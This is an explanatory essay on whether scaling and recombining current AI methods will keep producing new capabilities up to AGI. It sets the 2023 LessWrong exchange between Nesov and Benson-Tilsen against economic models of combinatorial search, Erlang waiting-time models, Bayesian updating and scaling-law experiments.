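# Will scaling and tinkering with recent AI methods keep producing new capabilities until AGI?

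## The forecast, the objection and what each claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, a machine that can do the full range of things human intelligence can do. There is no agreed definition more precise than this, and the answers to most questions about when AGI will arrive depend on the definition used. Researchers also disagree about whether the methods behind today's chatbots and coding agents can produce AGI at all.

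People often conflate two questions: whether new capabilities will keep appearing as researchers build bigger systems and try new combinations of methods, and whether that process will reach AGI before it stops producing them. Two writers on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk, treated the questions separately in July 2023. Vladimir Nesov, a frequent contributor, answered yes to the first and left the second open. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who works on existential risk from AI, expects the process to level off short of AGI.

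### How developers build a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. The network is essentially a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers begin with pretraining, in which they feed the network an enormous amount of text. After each prediction, a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the numbers slightly so that the word that actually came next would have scored a little higher. Developers don't specify skills like translation, arithmetic or programming in this procedure. The network learns them because they help it predict the next word.

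Scaling means doing much the same thing with more computing power (compute), more data or a bigger network. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, compared the results to progress through school in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written dialogue with Benson-Tilsen. He said OpenAI's GPT-1 wrote like an elementary-school pupil in June 2018, GPT-2 like a middle-schooler in February 2019, GPT-3 like a high-school student in June 2020, and GPT-4 like an undergraduate, in every subject at once, in March 2023. The comparison is his impression rather than a measurement. Among other caveats, Demski notes that GPT-4 did very well on the maths section of the SAT, the American college entrance test, but still made elementary-school mistakes in arithmetic.

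A network pretrained to imitate human writing can at best do what people can produce many examples of. In Demski's account, developers have raised this limit twice, first with human feedback. People compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the model towards answers that the second network scores highly. OpenAI used this step to make ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. The limit is then how well people can tell good answers from bad ones, though in practice it is lower because the people who give the feedback often work quickly.

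In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning models". Developers train these models by giving them problems whose answers a program can check, letting them write out long chains of reasoning, and reinforcing the chains that end in a correct answer. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains the model directly only on checkable problems, though some of the skill carries over to others. Reasoning models also use more inference compute, which is the compute used to produce an answer. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* compares more training to better quick intuition in a person, and more inference to better methodical thinking.

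No company had released a reasoning model when Nesov and Benson-Tilsen had their exchange. GPT-4 was about four months old.

### Nesov's forecast

Benson-Tilsen published *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* on 8 July 2023 under his username, TsviBT. He argued that AGI is not very likely to come very soon, and that people who want to prevent a catastrophe should also work on plans that pay off in 20 or 50 years. He also disputed the feeling that AGI could happen at any time, even though nobody has a design for it, because the old obstacles have gone. He compared this to expecting a bridge to stand up merely because nothing is stopping it.

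Nesov's comment under the post explains how a field can nevertheless make progress without a design, and when it should expect to stop. It comes down to five steps:

1. New parts make simple, informative experiments available. A part is any method, model or finding that researchers can combine with others.
2. Researchers can find such experiments by expert intuition. They do not need a theory that predicts the result.
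3. AI researchers in 2023 had many new parts, and had not yet put in enough time and effort to rule out further significant advances from simple tinkering with them.
4. Scaling had not run out of steam, and it supplies more parts, because it produces capabilities that nobody could have predicted from the particular experiment.
5. So people should expect advances for at least a few years, and more of them than usual, though they have no reason to expect any particular one.

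Step 5 predicts what Nesov calls "advancements of unspecified character". Forecasts of this kind are fairly common, though the phrase sounds evasive. A publisher who signs fifty first novels can expect one or two to succeed without knowing which.

The weakest inference is from step 3 to step 5. The fact that nobody has ruled out further advances is a reason to keep an open mind, but expecting them also requires believing that untried combinations work fairly often. In 2023 the support for that belief was mainly that recent combinations had worked. How often they work in general, and how that rate changes as the untried ones run out, are questions for formal models of search.

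Nesov conceded that further blind search becomes less likely to produce anything once researchers have tried many experiments and no new parts have appeared for a while. The remaining experiments are complicated, and only people with a stronger understanding can design them. Benson-Tilsen sees the whole problem of AGI in much the same way, but Nesov thought the field had not reached that point yet.

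He added two qualifications. First, the wave of progress might or might not run out before AGI, and there is no clear theory for predicting which. Second, current systems were already so impressive that even modest further gains, of a kind nobody can predict, might be enough. He thought this set the current wave apart from earlier ones in AI.

Benson-Tilsen replied that he too thought the wave special, but that this is a long way from being clearly on the ramp up to AGI. Nesov did not claim that it was clear. One has to look at how impressive the systems are and how many parts nobody has tinkered with yet, he answered, and turn that by intuition into a probability that the wave peters out first. He gave no number. He did name three signs that would justify lowering the estimate for AGI:

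- scaling stops producing novel capabilities;
- scaling reaches the limits of what is economically feasible;
- a year or two passes without a significant breakthrough.

On his account, the estimate can fall early because the failures of different experiments are not independent. Suppose, for illustration, that five lines of research each have a 30% chance of leading to AGI. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If all five rest on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, it is 30%. Someone who hears five stories about how AGI might come soon and treats them as separate bets will be far too confident. A conspicuous failure in one line also lowers the estimate for the other four.

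The signs are usable but imprecise. Nesov did not say what makes a capability "novel" or a breakthrough "significant", so two people could disagree about whether a given year contained one. The economic sign is the easiest to check, and it now has a rough date. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, growing funding cannot sustain the present pace of scaling beyond about 2029 unless AI delivers a transformative commercial success by then. Demski, in a dialogue with Benson-Tilsen, cites an analysis by Nesov for much the same point and concludes that if nobody has built a system far beyond human ability by 2030, the yearly chance of building one drops steeply.

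### Benson-Tilsen's objection

Benson-Tilsen's "conceptual AGI" view is that humanity will first make AGI by combining some set of significant ideas about intelligence, each on the scale of gradient descent, probability distributions, universal computation or search. He thinks such ideas depend heavily on a few people doing very good original thinking, and that many have to come in sequence because one insight makes the next possible. The view leaves open whether humanity already has all the ideas it needs, but Benson-Tilsen believes, "not super strongly", that some are still missing.

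He was reluctant to give probabilities, partly because people copy each other's numbers, and he labelled the ones he gave as crude guesses. As of July 2023 they were:

| Period | Probability that AGI arrives |
|---|---|
| Next 10 to 15 years | 3–10% |
| The following 45 years or so | 40–45% |
| Median | about 2075 |

Beyond that, he left a long tail to cover the collapse of civilisation, the possibility that AGI is extremely hard, and the very small chance that humanity agrees not to build it. He wrote that his near-term figure would have been even lower if he had not allowed for his own model being wrong. Spread evenly over the years, his numbers are between 0.2 and 1 percentage point a year at first and about 1 point a year afterwards.

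Why would the later decades be denser than the next one? His suggestion for a proper model makes the reason plain. He would start from a mixture of Erlang distributions, which describe the wait for k events that have to happen one after another, each at an average rate of λ per year. The chance that all k have happened within t years is

P = 1 − e^(−λt) × [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

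Suppose, for illustration, that researchers find one of the missing insights every ten years on average. If AGI needs one more insight, the chance of getting it within ten years is 63%. If it needs three, the chance is 8%, and if it needs five, the chance is below half a percent. Nobody knows how many are needed. Benson-Tilsen's low near-term probability amounts to a guess that the number is probably more than one or two, and his median of 2075 is so vague because that guess is weak.

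The post also addresses an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman, who pointed out in an interview that developers were scaling up compute four times as fast as during most of the history of AI. He argued that they were therefore running through the possible levels of input very quickly, which makes AGI unusually likely in any given year. Benson-Tilsen accepts this logic only if all the necessary inputs are growing. He says original thought about intelligence is growing only somewhat, because many of the new researchers work on scaling, applying and varying existing ideas, and adding people barely speeds up a sequence of insights.

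Benson-Tilsen and Nesov disagree here, since by tinkering Nesov means varying existing ideas. Benson-Tilsen's doubt about tinkering is clearest in his remarks on self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. He thinks the self-play of evolution, or of children, is much richer and contains more structural ideas than that of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned board games this way. People sometimes conclude from AlphaZero that the field now has self-play and needs only to apply it more widely. But most instances of a category are not its most powerful instance, so a list of parts can look nearly complete when researchers have only a weak version of each. This is a good objection to judging progress by checking components off a list. It is a weaker objection to Nesov's position, which requires only that the weak versions combine into something new and useful.

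Benson-Tilsen made his clearest statement on tinkering later, in a reply to another commenter under the same post. The commenter had several projects waiting for language models to become 100 to a million times faster. He said the cost of running them was falling tenfold a year, so he found timelines of 20 or 50 years hard to believe. Benson-Tilsen granted most of this. He expected a few more orders of magnitude of compute and efficiency to "unlock a bunch of new things to try", and some of those to raise some capabilities a lot, "in the theme of o3". He also expected the gains to level off, and was "confident but not extremely confident" of that. The reply has no firm date, but it must have been written after OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, in December 2024.

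He expects a plateau because he sees no good evidence of a process that would not have one. Language models made a real jump when developers first learned to use huge amounts of data and compute, but he does not see why progress should then continue without limit. Asked in effect what happens if training continues to grow, he put the chance of AGI by 2045 at very roughly 20%, mostly because the extra years leave time for better algorithms. He doubted that even a training run of 10³⁰ operations would produce AGI without them.

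Benson-Tilsen's view has hardly changed since 2023. In early 2025, during LessWrong's review of posts from 2023, he wrote that he still believed basically all of what he had written. Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, pressed him to name things that AI would not soon do. He named three: come up, unaided, with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own; do insightful science on its own; and match the language models of the day with 300 times less training data. He disliked the exercise because he expected that somebody could meet the letter of such a test and miss its point. Still, AI doing these things soon would count against his view, just as the three signs would count against Nesov's.

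In the dialogue with Demski, published in July 2025, he put the chance that the current work of OpenAI and similar companies leads to AGI by 2030 at under 4%. He understood Demski's estimate to be about 60%. Later, when a reader asked whether his timelines were as long as before, he answered that his median was "definitely at least after 2035", assuming nobody pauses AI research. This is a lower bound and doesn't replace his figure of 2075, since he said in the same reply that his views had changed little.

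### Where they agree

Nesov and Benson-Tilsen agree on more than the debate format suggests. After Nesov explained his view, Benson-Tilsen wrote that he was not really sure whether they disagreed, and pointed to his own estimate of 3–10%. Both expect further advances, but neither claims to know which ones or to have a theory of where they will end. Nesov agreed that planning for AGI in 20 or more years still made sense, because nobody knows that it will come sooner, though he thought that things were "looking grim". He expected the next few years to change the estimate significantly, in either direction. Benson-Tilsen feared that after those years people would announce that this time AGI really was close, and again neglect the slow plans.

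Nesov and Benson-Tilsen disagree about what to infer from an impressive system. Nesov thinks impressive performance suggests that the remaining distance may be short. Benson-Tilsen thinks people draw only half of the right conclusion. When a language model does something that seemed to require general intelligence, they should infer both that the model is surprisingly intelligent and that the task required less general intelligence than they had thought. How much to revise each view depends on what the models still lack, a question he addresses at greater length. But without some correction of this kind, Nesov's point that modest gains might be enough is much weaker.

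Both also argue openly from what is not known. Nesov's case rests on experiments that nobody has tried yet. In the 2025 dialogue, Benson-Tilsen restated his case that general intelligence probably takes several algorithmic ideas and that there is no strong evidence that the field has most of them. He argued that someone who does not know how many are missing should spread the probability of AGI's arrival over a long stretch of time. He applies this to both early and late forecasts, and in another comment he called both a median of 2029 and a probability below 0.05% for AGI by 2029 overconfident.

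Others have since taken the same divided position. In September 2025 the blogger Zvi published *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*. In a comment on the post, Thane Ruthenis called the rapid progress indisputable but rejected the claim that it was towards AGI. He was surer than ever that language models would not scale to AGI, though he still gave about a 20% chance to a group of outcomes in which they become a transformative technology or a catastrophe.

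### What counts as AGI

Benson-Tilsen defines AGI as something that has very large effects on the world in the same way humanity does. It develops ways of working things out, uses them to learn a great deal, and then builds powerful artefacts with what it has learned. He deliberately excludes some machines that could transform or end the world, such as a fairly narrow program that searches through arrangements of atoms until it finds a way to manufacture with atomic precision.

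Other definitions are based on performance at work. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A stricter definition could require a system to outperform skilled professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. A system that outperformed people in four-fifths of office jobs and failed in the rest might meet OpenAI's definition, but it would not meet the stricter one.

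Some forecasters avoid the term "AGI" and predict an economic effect instead. In a discussion between two researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, the threshold was US economic growth of more than 5% a year. According to the *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Matthew Barnett's median for crossing it was 2035 to 2040 and Ege Erdil's was 2055 to 2060. Forecasters can therefore use the same threshold and still disagree by about twenty years.

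At the other extreme, Demski uses "AGI" for the "merely-quite-general AI of today" and reserves "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for a system that can do almost anything better than people can. The models he was using by July 2025 could explain textbook category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, without any error he could find, but made basic mistakes when he asked for something slightly different. Such a model is AGI by his definition but nowhere near it by Benson-Tilsen's, and it fails both of the tests based on work.

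The same thing can happen with a much stronger system. Over the next ten years, AI might take over most office work, using skills that developers have trained into it one after another, without ever forming an important idea of its own. The wave would then have reached AGI by OpenAI's definition, but levelled off before AGI by Benson-Tilsen's. He predicts something close to this, and would be surprised if AI did not eliminate some millions of jobs within ten years. Nesov's comment doesn't define AGI, and his suggestion that modest further gains might suffice is much easier to accept if "AGI" means a machine that does most jobs than if it means one that can find the missing ideas for itself.

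## Theory: how a search through combinations speeds up or runs dry

Nesov infers that having many new parts to combine will lead to more advances. This follows if untried combinations succeed fairly often and researchers have the resources to try enough of them. Economists have modelled this kind of search for decades, and their models show what would have to be true for Nesov to be right. They study it because much economic growth seems to come from new ideas, which are often combinations of old ones.

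### More combinations than anyone can test

The economist Martin Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared invention to plant breeding, where a research station crosses existing varieties to get better ones. Inventors combine two existing ideas, spend money finding out whether the result works, and sometimes get a new idea, which they can then combine with all the others. His example was Edison, who tried thousands of materials in his light bulb before he found a filament that worked. Once the bulb existed, other people could use it in desk lamps and headlights.

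An essay on the economics of innovation, *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, illustrates this with numbers. It starts with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs work, testing them all yields about 49 new ideas. The 149 ideas now make 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new, and testing those yields another 61 ideas. Growth looks unremarkable for a few rounds, but the number of untested pairs then jumps from about 1.6 million in round five to 153 million in round six.

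Now suppose each test costs $1 million. The US economy of 2020, at about $21 trillion, could have paid for 21 million tests a year. That is enough to test every idea through round five, but only about a seventh of those in round six. From then on, the speed of progress depends on how much money goes into testing, not on the supply of ideas. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is our ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones.

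A long list of untried experiments is therefore good evidence that a field still has things to try, which is how Nesov used it, but it is little evidence of how fast the field will advance. If two fields each run a thousand tests a year, and their tests succeed equally often, they advance equally fast even if one has a million untried combinations and the other a billion.

The example also assumes that the success rate stays at 1% forever, which isn't guaranteed. In Weitzman's model, growth can stop altogether if combinations get harder to make as they get more complicated, and it can go to infinity if they get easier. The essay mentions AI as one thing that might make them easier.

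In the model of Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), people combine or modify the goods around them without planning. A pair of goods has some chance of yielding something useful, a triple has a smaller chance, and so on. They argue that this process has been the same for at least 200,000 years, and that it was certain to produce a long period of slow change followed by a sudden takeoff, which they identify with the Industrial Revolution. This is encouraging for anyone who believes in tinkering, since nobody in the model needs a theory of what they are doing. But the model describes change over 200,000 years, so it isn't much help in forecasting the next five.

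In practice, the success rate may depend on what is being combined. Animal breeders get results with almost no understanding of what happens inside the animal, and Benson-Tilsen thinks this works because they select from genes that evolution has already optimised. In his view, AI developers have nothing comparable to select from. He would expect AGI substantially sooner if they were varying and recombining emulations of human brains.

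A commenter under the post questioned a similar comparison, in which Benson-Tilsen likened making a strong mind to building a self-replicating organism without copying any existing DNA. The commenter replied that developers can copy from training data, and that learning algorithms have produced rich structure out of proportion to the understanding that went into them. This seems right. A pretrained language model is much better to tinker with than a random network, and nobody had one to combine with other parts in earlier decades. But the reply leaves open how much of what matters about human thinking the model gets from text.

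### The best of many tries

People mostly care how good the best idea is, which a count of the ideas that work doesn't measure. Such a count would include the candle and the light bulb simply as two useful sources of light. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), Charles Jones therefore gives every possible combination a quality, drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and assumes that people use only the best combination they have found.

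If each part can be in or out of a combination, 10 parts give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets and 20 parts give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. Most of these are useless, and Jones repeats a remark attributed to the economist George Akerlof that most combinations are like chicken ice cream. Whether the search speeds up or runs dry therefore depends on how rare the very good ones are.

Take an exponential tail, where the chance that a combination has quality above x is e^(−x). After N tests, the best result will typically be near the level that only one combination in N exceeds:

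e^(−x) = 1/N, so x = ln N

Going from 10 parts to 20 doubles ln N, from 6.9 to 13.9. The best result is therefore twice as good, but finding it takes about a thousand times as many tests.

Each extra part doubles the number of subsets, which adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the best result. The twenty-first part adds as much as the eleventh, but researchers need 1,048,576 more tests to explore it, compared with 1,024 for the eleventh. A laboratory that runs 1,000 tests a year would get through the first ten parts in about a year, but would need more than a thousand years for twenty. Its best result would be about 6.9 after one year, 7.6 after two and 9.2 after ten. The result would keep improving, but so slowly that most people would say it had levelled off.

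Jones also proves that, for any continuous distribution, the chance that a new test beats the best of N earlier independent tests is about 1 in N. A field that doubles its total number of tests therefore has an even chance of setting at least one new record, because the best of all the tests is equally likely to fall in either half. The frequency of records depends only on how fast the number of tests grows, while their size depends on the tail of the distribution.

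Nesov's forecast of continued advances is about how often they come, and it is fairly safe as long as experiments keep multiplying. His suggestion that modest advances might be enough for AGI is about their size. With an exponential tail, an improvement of 2 units takes about 7 times as many tests as researchers have done so far, and one of 10 units about 22,000 times as many. Nobody knows whether the remaining distance is modest in this sense.

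Other tails give very different results:

| Upper tail of quality | Best of N tests grows like | If the number of parts grows by a steady percentage and researchers test every subset |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto (very good combinations are fairly common) | N^(1/β) | Explosive growth |
| Lognormal | e^(√ln N) | Growth that keeps accelerating |
| Exponential | ln N | Steady percentage growth |
| Normal | √(ln N) | Steady percentage growth, at half the rate |
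| Gompertz (very good combinations are extremely rare) | ln(ln N) | The same absolute gain each year |
| Uniform (quality has a maximum) | Approaches the maximum | Growth fades out |

With a Pareto tail and β = 2, going from 10 parts to 20 would make the best result 32 times as good instead of twice as good. Nobody has measured which row describes AI methods. Researchers can plot existing results, but the part of the tail that matters lies beyond the best of them. The shape of the tail also depends on the units. If a score has a Pareto tail, its logarithm has an exponential one, so two people could look at the same experiments and disagree about whether the gains are shrinking.

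### What it takes to keep going

Jones wanted to explain how economies have managed steady growth, and the middle rows of the table do this under two conditions.

The number of parts has to keep growing by a steady percentage, which in his model requires a growing number of researchers. The long-run relation is

growth rate of parts = d × growth rate of researchers / (1 − s)

Here d is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and s is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier, or negative if the easy ones have already been made. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4% a year. With d = 1 and s = 0, the number of parts also grows by 4%. With d = 0.5 and s = −1, it grows by 1%. If the number of researchers stops growing, the percentage growth in parts falls towards zero.

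Researchers also have to evaluate every subset, and the number of subsets soon becomes enormous. Jones replies that they can reject bad combinations, such as chicken ice cream, at a glance and need time only for the good ideas. He points out that chess grandmasters often find the best move without searching billions of positions. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* explains why progress slows down if Jones is wrong and every test uses real resources. The budget grows by a steady percentage at best, while the number of tests needed for steady progress grows faster.

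The result therefore depends on the "expert intuition" in Nesov's argument. A huge space of combinations helps researchers as long as they can tell which experiments are worth running. If their intuition gets worse as the combinations get more complicated, the remaining space is of little use. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl built a model with this feature, described in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, in which progress slows but never stops. They doubt that AI can remove the problem, since 266 parts already have about as many subsets as there are atoms in the observable universe. AI could still push the limit back a long way in a particular field.

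Shortcuts can also limit a search. Benson-Tilsen discusses the idea of evolving AGI inside a computer, given enough computing power. He expects that many of the tricks for reducing the computation needed would also cut off important directions of search, so the process would gradually stall. Human intuition can limit a search in the same way. Researchers who have learned what works with language models will quickly find good experiments of a familiar type, but may dismiss the strange ones.

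Jones's calculation has another weakness when applied to AI. He assumes that the quality of each combination is independent of the others and leaves correlated draws to later research, although he thinks his result would hold if the correlation decays quickly. Many current AI experiments start from similar pretrained models, so their results are correlated. A million such experiments could be equivalent to far fewer independent draws. Nesov made much the same point about failures, and it also applies to successes.

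### Harder to find, but still being found

If researchers find the easy improvements first, each further improvement should take more work. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by comparing the rate of progress in a field with the amount of research going into it. Songyuan Teng's *Innovation through Recombination* (2025) summarises their finding that research productivity has fallen sharply in semiconductors, agriculture and medical technologies.

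Jones's model predicts this finding for a field that is still advancing, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that technological progress is ending. With an exponential tail, a field that has run 1,024 tests needs about 1,760 more to improve its best result by one unit, and about 4,780 more for the next unit. Research productivity falls continually, but progress continues if research effort grows fast enough to offset the decline. The finding is strong evidence against a forecast that assumes continued advances with constant effort.

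Patents support the same conclusion. An older model by Samuel Kortum uses a Pareto tail, so each new idea is a large step and a constant number of them a year is enough for steady growth. Patent counts fit that model for a while, with US inventors receiving around 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. But in 2019 the US patent office granted 390,000, nearly half of them to US inventors. Jones also uses a count of "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones. That count rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. Economic growth didn't speed up to match, which suggests many more ideas, each adding less to growth.

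This is weak evidence for a particular tail. The breakthrough series collapsed during the Second World War and was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980, and changes in patent law have affected what people patent. Jones says none of these measures is perfect.

A field can also stop finding new parts without running out of new combinations. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) examined US patents and found that the creation of new technological capabilities had slowed significantly, but inventors kept producing new combinations of existing ones, and the space of possible combinations was still practically infinite.

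Teng's study of patented anti-allergy drugs makes the distinction more concrete, because chemists can list a drug's parts. He broke the drugs down into functional groups, the small clusters of atoms that govern how a molecule behaves. From 1990 to 2010, 79% of the new drugs were new combinations of known groups, while 13% contained a group not previously used in these drugs. The share with new groups fell over time. Teng then fitted a model of competing firms to the data. When he removed recombination from the model, growth fell by 80% in the short run and eventually to zero.

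Of the economic evidence, this comes about closest to Nesov's position, because the industry has kept going for decades mainly by rearranging parts it already had. But the growth figures come from a model fitted to a single kind of medicine. A new combination also isn't necessarily a much better drug. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, the stock market reacted more strongly to those with a new functional group, and later patents cited them more. If AI is like this, AI developers could produce new capabilities for many years without finding the parts that Benson-Tilsen thinks are missing.

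### Waiting for several insights

The models so far treat progress as general improvement with no specific endpoint. If AGI needs specific missing ideas, as Benson-Tilsen thinks, even the best of a million combinations won't produce it when all of them lack one of those ideas. His Erlang model, in which researchers find k insights one after another at a rate of λ a year, fits this case better.

Suppose the rate is fast, at one insight every two years, or λ = 0.5:

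| Missing insights (k) | Average wait | Chance of finishing within 5 years | Chance of finishing within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 92% | 99% |
| 3 | 6 years | 46% | 88% |
| 10 | 20 years | 0.03% | 3% |

People who agree about how fast the field finds insights can therefore give estimates ranging from near certainty to near impossibility because they disagree about k. There is no way to count ideas that nobody has had. One can list the things that current systems do badly, but the number of ideas needed to fix them could be smaller or larger than the number of weaknesses on the list.

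A commenter who thought the post had held up well after two years asked Benson-Tilsen why he seemed fairly confident that the distance was large. The commenter suggested that a clever design for continuous training might be enough, with little new conceptual progress. If it learned less efficiently than people do, developers might make up the difference with brute force. In the model's terms, k might be 1, or computing power might substitute for some of the insights. Benson-Tilsen answered that brute force can push the frontier of what AI can do outwards only a little at any given time, though neither he nor the commenter had measurements to offer.

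Benson-Tilsen's claim that extra researchers barely speed up a sequence of insights doesn't follow from the Erlang model alone. If ten independent groups each had the same chance of finding the next insight, together they would find insights ten times as fast as one group, and ten insights would take two years on average instead of twenty.

One reason is that the groups aren't independent. Benson-Tilsen notes that many new AI researchers are correlated with each other. Ten groups with the same training, who read the same papers, will try many of the same things and may be worth only two or three independent groups. The other reason is that some of the work in each step has to happen in order. Somebody has to absorb the previous insight, run the experiments it suggests and work out why they failed. If a step takes two years and this work takes up one of those years, even an unlimited number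 of researchers can only cut ten steps from twenty years to ten. If the insights didn't depend on each other, ten groups could take one each. At the original rate of one insight every two years per group, they would finish all ten in about six years on average.

He applies the same reasoning to AI that speeds up AI research. If a program spends 50% of its time on one task and 25% on each of two others, cutting the first task to about 1% of its original running time makes the program about twice as fast. Making that task another ten times faster achieves almost nothing. So he wants to know whether AI helps more and more with every part of research, including coming up with really new ideas. An AI that is brilliant at writing code and running experiments would speed up research only until the other parts became the bottleneck.

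Nesov could accept the model and dispute what determines λ. If expert intuition and cheap experiments can find the missing ideas, λ grows with computing power and the stock of parts, but it grows much more slowly if the ideas depend on a few people's original thinking about intelligence. The field's history has examples of both, and the model can't show which case applies.

### What to conclude from a dry spell

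Nesov said that a year or two without a significant breakthrough would be a reason to lower the estimate for AGI. We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much to lower it, but some of the inputs would be guesses.

Suppose the pool of parts is either live, and produces one breakthrough a year on average, or spent, and produces one every ten years. Start at 80% for live and 20% for spent. If breakthroughs arrive at random at these rates, the chance of seeing none in two years is e^(−2), or 13.5%, for a live pool and e^(−0.2), or 81.9%, for a spent one. After two empty years,

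P(live) = (0.8 × 0.135) / (0.8 × 0.135 + 0.2 × 0.819) ≈ 40%

One empty year would have lowered the estimate to 62%, and a third would lower it to 21%. A single breakthrough during the two years would have raised it to 87%. The chance of at least one breakthrough in the following year fell from 52% at the start to 31% after two empty years. That is a large drop, but not enough to conclude that the wave is over.

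These are probabilities that advances continue. To get a probability of AGI, one also has to guess how likely a live pool is to produce it, which depends on how many insights are missing. Years without AGI can raise or lower that probability. Suppose researchers need exactly three insights at λ = 0.5, and five years pass without AGI. The chance of AGI in the next five years rises from 46% to 77%, because they have probably found some of the three in the meantime. Someone who thinks 1, 3 and 10 missing insights equally likely also starts at 46%, but after five years without AGI puts most of the weight on 10 and gives only 32% for the next five. Someone who is sure that AGI needs just a few more steps can reasonably become more optimistic with each year that it fails to arrive, but few people have good grounds for being that sure.

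The update also depends on what counts as a breakthrough. If an observer recognises only half of the real ones, two years without a recognised breakthrough provide only as much evidence as one year would if they recognised them all, and the estimate falls to 62% instead of 40%. Someone with a lower bar should expect breakthroughs more often and worry sooner when none appear. If a live pool produces three a year and everything else is unchanged, two empty years reduce the probability that the pool is live to about 1%.

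The live rate is the easiest input to estimate, since people can agree on a definition and count past cases. The spent rate has no past cases to count, because nobody can say what this pool of parts produces when exhausted until that has happened. The starting probability is a judgement that strongly affects the result. Someone who begins at 95% instead of 80% is still at 76% after the same two empty years.

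## Controlled experiments on scale and on single methods

Nesov thinks scaling produces capabilities that nobody could have predicted, and his forecast depends on it continuing to do so. Researchers can test whether scaling has this effect by training models of different sizes and comparing what they can do. They can also add or remove one method at a time to estimate roughly how much tinkering has achieved so far.

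### The scaling law

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, developers track a number called the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss falls in a regular way as networks and datasets grow, and researchers call the formula for this a scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues popularised the most widely used one in 2022, according to Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*. In its usual symbols it is

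L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A and α describe the error that comes from having too small a network. A sets how large this error is, and α sets how fast it shrinks as N grows.
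- B and β do the same for the error that comes from having too little data.

If α = 0.34, halving the model-size term A/N^α takes 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as many parameters. Halving it again takes another factor of 7.7, or about 59 times the original number. In this formula, adding parameters always helps, but each halving takes several times as many additional parameters as the last, and no amount of scaling reduces E.

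Larger networks also need more data, and the compute C for a training run is roughly proportional to N × D. If developers split their compute optimally between network size and data, the loss above E falls in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The shape of this law is well established, but the exponent varies a lot between experiments. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured 0.093, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had found 0.154 with different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens. Halving the loss above E takes about 90 times as much compute with an exponent of 0.154, and about 1,700 times as much with 0.093.

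Researchers can also miss the scaling law if they tune their models badly. Before each run they choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Lourie and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters and tried many combinations of settings at each size. They saw no law with 4 combinations per size and a rough one with 64, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Good settings were easier to find for larger models, as the share of combinations that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

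This is a problem for tinkering, because researchers usually try new ideas on small models first to save money. If they test each idea with only a few settings, they may reject a good idea or adopt a bad one that they happened to tune well. Such mistakes have been expensive. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should increase parameters much faster than data, so developers trained several early language models on too little data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same rate. Other researchers have since traced the disagreement to choices of method that mostly affect small models, including how Kaplan and colleagues tuned theirs.

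### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A lower loss means better guesses about the next token, which isn't in itself a capability people care about. In 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out that developers could predict a large model's loss quite well but often couldn't predict its capabilities. The same year, Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Nesov's premise about scaling is close to this claim.

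Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the test. Suppose a task has a ten-token answer and gives credit only if all ten tokens are right. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time. If its accuracy per token rises to 95%, it gets the whole answer right about 60% of the time. Steady improvement per token would therefore look like a jump on a chart of whole answers.

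| Accuracy per token | Ten-token answer all correct | Hundred-token answer all correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | practically never |
| 80% | 11% | practically never |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Schaeffer's argument is good, but it weakens Nesov's premise less than people sometimes think. Someone who wants a working program has no use for one in which 95% of the tokens are right, so the jump in whole answers is real to them. The hundred-token column also shows that small gains in accuracy keep bringing longer tasks within reach, even when the model is already nearly perfect at short ones. The argument does weaken the claim that nobody could have predicted the jump, since a researcher who had tracked accuracy per token could have seen it coming.

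Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) note in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that a better metric removes the jump on some tasks, but that Zhao and colleagues found others that remained "stubbornly emergent".

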